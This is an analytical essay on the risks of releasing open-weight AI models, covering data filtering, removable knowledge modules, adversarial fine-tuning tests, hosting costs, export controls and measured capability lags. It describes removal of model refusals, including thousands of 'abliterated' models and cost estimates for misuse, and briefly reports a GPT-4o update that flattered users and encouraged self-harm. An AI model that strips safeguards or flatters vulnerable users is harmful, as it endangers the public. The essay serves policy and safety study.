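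Filtering training data seems to work best for precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models safer, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. Cybersecurity is difficult because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

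Researchers have also tried to strengthen filtering with additions to training. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed in deliberately false biology, the models often scored higher on the dangerous questions instead of lower. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed the weights away from predicting medical text well. To bring a model with 1 billion weights to an unfiltered model's loss, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. Medical text was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and stronger suppression somewhat worsened the model's performance on other text. A twentyfold increase also matters less if the original attack costs under $100.

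### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering removes knowledge from a model for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. Training a second, unfiltered model for the laboratory would solve this but roughly double the cost. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get both models from one training run. The company AE Studio did most of the work, in collaboration with Anthropic.

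A method called GRAM gives the network a module for each dangerous subject, made up of a small group of extra neurons in every layer. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module together to predict the next token. The resulting update mainly changes the module, while the general weights stay partly or wholly frozen. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete after training. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

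A developer could then publish the weights without the dangerous modules and offer the complete model to approved users on its own servers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mentioned the work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

In the most realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. Deleting a GRAM module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering did, with almost no loss of other abilities. The deletion also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method regained the knowledge almost completely. LoRA, an existing method that trains small add-ons to a filtered model, did about as well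 as GRAM in this test.

GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. An ordinary filter then misses much of the dangerous text, and the model learns from it. With GRAM, most of that knowledge still went to the right module, so deleting the module removed more of it than filtering did. This would be useful because nobody can label web-scale data perfectly. But the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier would probably keep missing the same unusual kinds of document.

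Roland and colleagues also tested seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Removing the virology module left larger models further behind complete models of the same size. But larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones. A government worried about a fixed level of dangerous ability should care more about absolute ability than about the gap with a complete model.

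Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can complete tasks. Roland and colleagues still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. GRAM resists fine-tuning about as well as filtering does, so an attacker with the right data could probably teach the published version what the developer deleted.

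### Testing the worst case before release

Since others can remove an open-weight model's refusals, a test that only counts refusals can be very misleading. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with model size. A better test is to modify the model as a capable attacker would and measure its dangerous abilities before releasing the weights.

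OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version trained with a web browser. The hacking version trained on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

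The biology tests covered unwritten laboratory know-how, mistakes in experimental procedures, and questions about biological threats that required long written answers. For hacking, the researchers used professional-level exercises kept out of training, and five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a sequence of steps.

The test with long written answers shows why the modification was necessary. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above human experts. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. The researchers also had the model answer some questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores.

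OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that informed the release. The first was whether an attacker could modify the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach this level in biology or hacking. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, an existing open model already scored about as well.

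This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, but the safety margin in biology may have been thin. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The modified model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but about equally well on average in four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. OpenAI also set the threshold and made the decision itself. The result shows only what its staff could get out of the model in 2025, and somebody who downloads gpt-oss today may have better data and tools.

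Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly covers models from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. In 2026, Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 by releasing it in stages. Tse and colleagues, in an account that Z.AI helped to write, describe how approved security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the company time to find problems, although a staged release alone does not show what an attacker could do with the weights. In the same framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight models, and ask developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the data, training methods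 or the model's tools.

### What a developer cannot undo

The timing of these tests matters because a developer can do little with the results after releasing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

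The developer of a flawed open-weight model can take down its own files and publish a corrected version, which makes the old one harder to find. But copies on private machines keep working, and their owners can share them. The correction protects only those who install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version. A flaw that nobody knew about at release, such as a dangerous ability that the tests missed, also stays in every existing copy, even if the next version fixes it.

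Honest users may also keep using a flawed model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can make them fail together. To fix the flaw, each company has to learn of it, replace the model and probably repeat its fine-tuning. Some will not bother, and others may not know which model is in the software they bought.

The same permanence protects users from the developer and from governments. A hospital with its own copy of a model would not lose it through an order like the one against Fable 5. But the developer gains some value by waiting, because it can still publish the weights later.

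Researchers have looked for forms of release that a developer could still reverse. One option is to split the model so that users run part of it and the developer's server runs the rest, which lets the developer disable the model by stopping the server. However, users may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small, and the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the answers. A second option is to lock the model to particular secure chips, but many developers and users lack the specialised hardware this requires. A third is to encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than the billions in current language models. None of these options is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users could not run the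 whole model independently. At best, they could serve as a trial stage before such a release.

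## Who can run a downloaded model: hardware, cloud hosts and repositories

Running a published model requires hardware with enough memory to hold it. Few people own such hardware for the largest open-weight models, so most have to rent it or send their questions to a company that runs the model for them. These companies can refuse service, even though the developer no longer can once the model is published. Small models run on home computers, so people can use them without relying on a company that might refuse.

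### Memory, speed and rent

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Engineers can round the finished weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This saves half or three-quarters of the memory but loses some accuracy. The Wire China (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, its weights need 2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. A recent accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory holds about a fifth of that, so K3 needs at least five. A model with 120 billion parameters, also at 4 bits, needs 60 gigabytes and fits on a single accelerator.

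The table also shows how many older H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, are needed to hold the weights, and what they would cost to rent at $4 per GPU per hour. This rate is roughly the one implied by the fine-tuning costs that Maiwald and colleagues reported in 2026. Prices differ between providers and fall with longer contracts.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 288 GB accelerators at 4 bits | H100s at 4 bits | Rent for the H100s |
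|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 5 | 18 | $72 an hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 2 | 5 | $20 an hour |
| Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion) | 810 GB | 203 GB | 1 | 3 | $12 an hour |
| A model with 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 1 | 1 | $4 an hour |
| A model with 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 | 1 | None on a personal computer |

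Running K3 for a day would therefore cost about $1,700. That makes it too expensive for a hobbyist to run continuously, but a criminal group could easily afford to use it for a few days.

These are minimum figures. Five 288-gigabyte accelerators have only 40 gigabytes left once they hold K3's weights. The model also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. A company that serves many customers would need considerably more hardware.

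A mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token, but different tokens need different weights, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. The design does make slow hardware more usable, because the machine only has to read the active weights to produce a token. At 4 bits each, these come to 18.5 gigabytes. Ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than an accelerator's, delivers something like 100 gigabytes a second, enough for about five tokens a second. A workstation with enough of this memory could therefore run V3 and produce a 1,000-token answer in about three minutes. That is too slow for a business serving customers, but a patient person with a few questions could tolerate it.

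### How much use runs through hosts

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Companies called hosts load the weights onto their own accelerators and sell access, just as OpenAI sells access to GPT. The most widely quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens OpenRouter processed in mid-2026. Lawfare gives the same percentage as Chinese open-weight models' share of usage among the top models, and reports that their share of traffic was less than 2% in late 2024.

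All of this traffic goes through somebody's servers, so hosted use of open models is clearly large. But the figures come from one router and leave out everyone who runs a model privately. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. National Law Review reports more than one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, but one download can serve a whole company, and an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times. Nobody can work out from these numbers what share of open-model use a host could stop.

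Even a reliable figure for the share of use that goes through cloud hosts would be a poor guide to misuse. People who want to avoid monitoring have the most reason to run their own copy, so hosts probably see a smaller fraction of dangerous use than of use in general.

### Hosts and cloud companies

A host can see as much as the provider of a closed model, so a government could require it to use the same safeguards or to stop offering a particular model. But voluntary checks by a single host are easy to avoid, because a customer who dislikes them can find the same weights at another host, an option Anthropic's customers don't have with Claude. A legal duty on every host in a country would be more effective, though it wouldn't cover hosts abroad.

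The US government has reportedly considered going further by putting more companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American firms liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Sharma argues that China gives weights away to sell the services around them. If so, a ban on American hosts could send foreign customers to Chinese cloud companies, where the US government would have even less influence over safeguards.

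It is also uncertain how far existing export law covers hosts. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. The government issued its June 2026 order on Fable 5 on the assumption that it could control such access. If courts agreed, officials might try a similar order against an American host of an open model, though it would be harder to justify when foreigners can download the same weights.

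A cloud company that only rents out machines knows much less than a host. Its customer loads the model and sends the requests, so the company has billing records but normally can't see the requests. Know-your-customer checks like those proposed for training would tell it more about the customer, but they would not identify someone running K3, because eighteen H100s for a day is an ordinary order. To enforce a ban on a particular model, the company would have to search the machines its customers rent, which would be a serious intrusion on all of them and would fail against anyone who encrypts or disguises the files.

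The most important recent rule on rented chips is aimed at much larger customers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the rule in November 2026, and it covers remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that before the rule, companies headquartered in China could not legally buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on chip sales.

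Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit is about 750 H100s. That many chips could hold 41 copies of K3 at 4 bits. At the speed assumed in the earlier estimate of a large training run, they could also do about 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year. The limit therefore restricts large training runs and services with many users, but a company could run a downloaded model while staying well below it.

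The rule can still affect hosts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but provides models to a Chinese company. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Data centres therefore have a strong commercial reason to question their customers, because they may not get more chips otherwise.

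BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its powers, but Congress has not passed it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the Senate text covers renting out bare machines, but not cases where the same customers train on a managed platform. The House text extends to hosted software, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. A law limited to bare machines would not cover the companies that host open models and can see how people use them.

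### Repositories and chip sellers

A repository such as Hugging Face stores model files and distributes copies. Its operator can track which models people upload, how often others download them and, for models that require a login, which accounts downloaded them, but it can't track what happens to a copy after the download. A government could require a repository to withhold a new model until the developer files test results, to verify who downloads it, or to remove it. The repository could also take down modified versions advertised as having no safeguards.

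Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory safety review is ineffective unless a government can restrict access to the models that fail. It also reports journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The largest models take longer than that to download. K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but that is still far too little time for a government to test a model, reach a decision and order its removal.

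The time before publication is more useful. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, which gave outsiders 11 days to measure what the model could do. A rule requiring repositories to wait for test results could use such a gap, but it would bind only repositories within the government's reach, and a Chinese developer can publish through a Chinese one. Delay and removal make a model harder for casual users to find, which may help if many would-be attackers are unskilled, but they would do little more than slow a determined attacker.

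Chip sellers are even further from the use of a model. They know the first buyer and the destination, and governments can require them to get licences, question their customers and report sales. The November rule added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. WilmerHale notes an exemption for recipients with American headquarters or parent companies if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

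These controls can make it expensive for a foreign company to serve an open model to millions of people, but they can't do much to stop someone from running a single copy. Five accelerators are hard to notice among the thousands in a normal data centre, and the controls don't affect chips that people already own. A gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with 40 billion parameters at 4 bits, and no seller could tell that a customer bought it for that purpose.

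### Export controls on the weights themselves

The United States also tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, BIS introduced a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to every destination. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights even to its own data centre abroad, unless an exception applied. The requirement did not cover open-weight models.

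BIS excluded published weights from its controls partly because American export controls generally leave out technology that is already public. A licence is a decision about a particular recipient, and published information has none. BIS also judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks at the time. Politics may also have contributed, and Just Security connects the exclusion with the intense backlash against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. It argues that controls on open models would be easy to evade and would damage innovation and American influence, and that each model's risk should determine how its developer releases it.

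The exclusion also weakened the control on closed models. BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert a worse model when a better one was free. The reasoning is sound, but under this exemption each strong open release would have narrowed the control, including releases by foreign companies that BIS could not regulate.

The government never enforced the rule, and a separate rule in November 2026 formally rescinded it, including its control on weights. Officials can still restrict a particular hosted model by letter, as they did with Fable 5.

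Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The memory that models require supports a limited version of this claim. A licence requirement can delay a delivery of 750 accelerators, and a government can order a host to stop serving a model. Neither measure can reach a copy on a private machine, and more people can run smaller models this way.

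Action is most effective before a model is published, and for K3 that meant action in China. Beijing has so far encouraged open models. The Wire China reports that on the day after K3's announcement, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. Beijing's position may be changing, as China's Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies on 16 October 2026, several of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would ban the export of 14 of these and require a licence for the other 26, and that companies must already register such exports while the draft is open for comment.

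Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it abroad or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. An open-weight release comes with a licence that anyone in the world can use, so officials could perhaps treat it as licensing technology abroad. ChinaTalk considers it less clear what counts as exporting an AI model than what counts as exporting a physical good. If China required licences for publishing weights, it could hold back future Kimi or Qwen models, which no American rule can do.

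An American licence for publishing weights would also raise a free-speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech either way. Regulating hosts or chips would mostly avoid this question, because it would restrict a service or a product.

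### Whether costly inference makes open weights matter less

Hosts and cloud companies have more influence over open models when those models are expensive to run. In early 2025, Ord argued that inference scaling would have this effect and make open weights less important. The developer pays once for abilities that come from pre-training, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, but each user has to pay for long reasoning on every task. A free model that is expensive to run is less attractive to honest users and less dangerous if malicious users get it. Ord applied the same reasoning to stolen weights, since a thief running the model on a commercial scale would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved in training costs.

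This is a good argument about large-scale use, such as running a business or a mass fraud campaign on an open model, but not about someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. Suppose an attacker rents 24 H100s, enough to run K3 with room for working memory, and generates a total of 1,000 tokens a second by running many attempts at once. The 10-million-token answer discussed earlier would take under three hours and cost about $270. The speed is an assumption, but at a tenth of it the cost would still be under $3,000.

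The argument also assumes that users do the extra reasoning themselves. Ord's essay considers the possibility that the developer instead uses long reasoning during training, then trains the model to reach the same results with less. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way. Each version of the network learned to predict the moves that the previous version had found through a long search. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, users get much of the benefit of the extra reasoning without paying for it.

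The other main reply to Ord is that models are becoming more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that developers now improve models through better algorithms, better designs and more efficient inference, which can make AI cheaper and available on more kinds of device. Quantisation alone cuts the number of H100s needed for K3's weights from 70 to 18. Distillation can reduce hardware needs further, as the small models made from R1 showed.

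Suppose a dangerous task takes 100 times as much inference as its user can afford today. If only chips improved, with computing power per dollar doubling every 2.1 years as Heim and Koessler estimated, the task would become affordable after about 14 years. If the total cost fell fourfold a year, the rate Ord gave for the falling value of a trained GPT-4-level model, it would take 3.3 years. Ord's figure is for training, and inference costs may not follow it exactly. The reply to Ord therefore depends much more on better algorithms and smaller models than on cheaper hardware.

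Small models can also store fewer facts than large ones, and one that does well on common benchmarks may still fail at a long, specialised task. An abuser who wants insulting messages or simple scams can already produce them without a host, but one who needs the abilities of a model like K3 probably still needs a host, unless they own a small cluster. Controls on hosts and rented chips are most useful while a dangerous ability is limited to models too large for a personal computer. They stop working for that ability once a smaller model has it, so regulators who rely on them need to keep testing the best models that fit on a personal computer.

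## How much risk a weight release adds

Publishing weights is irreversible, but it adds little danger if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the risk if the developer publishes the weights minus the risk if it doesn't, all else equal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, links the concept to a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, which found that most earlier research on misuse was too incomplete to make this comparison. Later in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied the concept to open-weight models and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

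### What attackers would use instead

The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a novice has a 4% chance of completing a dangerous task with a search engine, 6% with a hosted model and its safeguards, 9% with the best existing open-weight model, and 10% with the newly released one. The release then adds six percentage points compared with search, four compared with the hosted model, and one compared with the older open model. A critic of the release will be tempted to cite the six-point increase, and its developer the one-point increase.

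The developer has the better case here, because an attacker would use the best tool available. But a good baseline also has to include models that will be released soon. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, holding back the weights prevents only three months of extra risk. This excuse works only for a developer that is catching up with other open models, because the leading developer's release becomes the baseline for everyone else.

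Small additions can accumulate into a large one when each release is measured against the risk left by the last. If ten releases in a row each add 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, yet each developer can truthfully report adding only 5%. Measuring every release against a fixed starting point would reveal the growth, but it would attribute the whole increase to the tenth developer, even though the total would still rise by 55% if that developer alone held back. Risk doesn't have to build up like this, because defenders may fix the weaknesses that an older model could exploit, which lowers the baseline.

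OpenAI claims that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, and the company's own biology tests support this. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, according to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were all within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But a test is poor at measuring further gains when every leading model already scores close to the experts. It also can't show how much risk the open models had added together by the time gpt-oss was released.

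### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually compare open models with hosted ones by measuring how far behind they are in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index of ability and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until a better open model comes out. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

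Others have used different tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, and a similar estimate of four months from Epoch AI. For cybersecurity, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, gives another estimate. The British and American governments have also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AI Research Verified's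 *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) summarises the results.

| Estimate, all from 2026 | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, April (The Decoder) | Open models in general | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, May (AI Research Verified) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, coding, science, reasoning and maths | About 8 months |
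| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September (Tom's Hardware) | Open models in general | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's broad set of tests but only five on AISI's short cyber tasks. The cyber lag was down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. Barry's later figure is no smaller than AISI's, so the gap may not keep closing.

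A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability between open and closed models. Lyptus found that since 2024 the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months, which happens to equal its estimate of the lag. Open models would therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a larger gap in ability. The lag is also longer for people with modest hardware. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points below.

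### What the government tests measured

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

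In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the larger Kimi K3, before Moonshot published its weights. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone gives it initial access. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a path for the attack.

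K3 did worse on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. It never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. So in July 2026 an open release clearly added to what other open models could do, but still fell well short of the best closed models.

Public benchmarks can make the gap look smaller than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. I would trust the private test more, because developers can't train for a test they haven't seen.

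A larger problem for estimating marginal risk is that CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public uses those models with the safeguards on. When CAISI tested safeguards separately, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI used only prompts in these tests, and anyone with the weights can remove the remaining refusals. An open model that is six months behind in ability may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a better hosted model that blocks the work, and the measured lag does not include this advantage.

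Developers' own figures show how much the added risk can vary from test to test. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published version solved 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces a results table in which a model from DeepSeek's open-weight V4 series scored 85.7% on the same test. By that measure, K3.1 Pro added nothing new, though the unrestricted version would have. But K3.1 Pro did add something on the Chrome flaws, where it scored 74.7, far above GLM-5.3's 54.4. All these figures come from Moonshot and aren't directly comparable with CAISI's.

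### Whether models help novices

Researchers measure how much a model helps a person by running uplift trials, because tests on the model alone can't establish this. One group works with AI, a control group works without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, in which novices answered questions about biosecurity. Those with access to several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, were about four times as accurate as those with only ordinary internet search.

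A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 gave a much less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on virus research. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

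The two results are compatible because a model can explain a procedure to people who then fail to carry it out. Much laboratory skill comes only with practice. The laboratory trial is the better guide to physical harm, but it was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The two percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

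The models in both trials are also old. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

Neither trial measured the marginal risk of publishing weights, because both compared using AI with using the internet. Someone deciding whether to release weights needs to know what a person could do with them, after removing the model's refusals, that the same person could not do with a hosted model or an older downloadable one.

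### Who gains from having the weights

The risk a weight release adds depends on the attacker. Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, existing equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five tiers, with money running from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time from less than a day to more than six months. A small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and time, and a single label such as "low-resourced" would hide that.

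Technical skill does most to separate those who need the weights from those who don't. At the lowest tier, people can only write prompts in somebody else's app. At the second they can run a model themselves, at the third they can build tools and automated workflows around it, and at the fourth they can alter its weights. The highest tier is for those who invent new methods. Combining these tiers with what hosted services already offer gives a rough picture:

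| Attacker | Help from a hosted model | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| A novice who can only write prompts | Answers, subject to refusals and account bans | Little directly, but a lot if somebody else offers a version without refusals |
| A small group that can run a model | The same, with a risk that the provider notices a pattern | Privacy, unlimited attempts and no bans |
| A group that can fine-tune | Some fine-tuning, under the provider's eye | Removal of refusals and training on its own specialised data |
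| A state with its own leading AI developer | Little that it can't build | Little, apart from savings |
| A state or large criminal organisation without one | Useful help that the provider can cut off | Probably the most, because it has money and staff but no comparable model |

This is reasoning from the attributes, not a finding about real attackers. The first row shows a limit of any scheme that rates attackers one at a time: one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with thousands who couldn't have done it themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual word for models modified this way. Money isn't much of a barrier either. Renting chips for the few hours needed to produce a very long answer from Kimi K3 would cost about $270 by the earlier estimate, well within the lowest tier.

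An expert needs little help from a model and a complete beginner may be unable to use that help, so the largest gains could go to people in between, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses. A trial that recruits only beginners would miss those gains.

The taxonomy is mainly useful in practice for making tests comparable. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found some precise descriptions of attackers. Magic, an AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers describe the attacker only as "well-resourced", or not at all. If one developer has a lone novice in mind and another a funded team, their estimates of marginal risk measure different things. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have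 the least control over who uses their models.

### Defenders and attackers

Defenders can download the same weights, and the companies behind the open letter of 24 July 2026 argued that defenders gain more than attackers do. When Willison wrote *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late.

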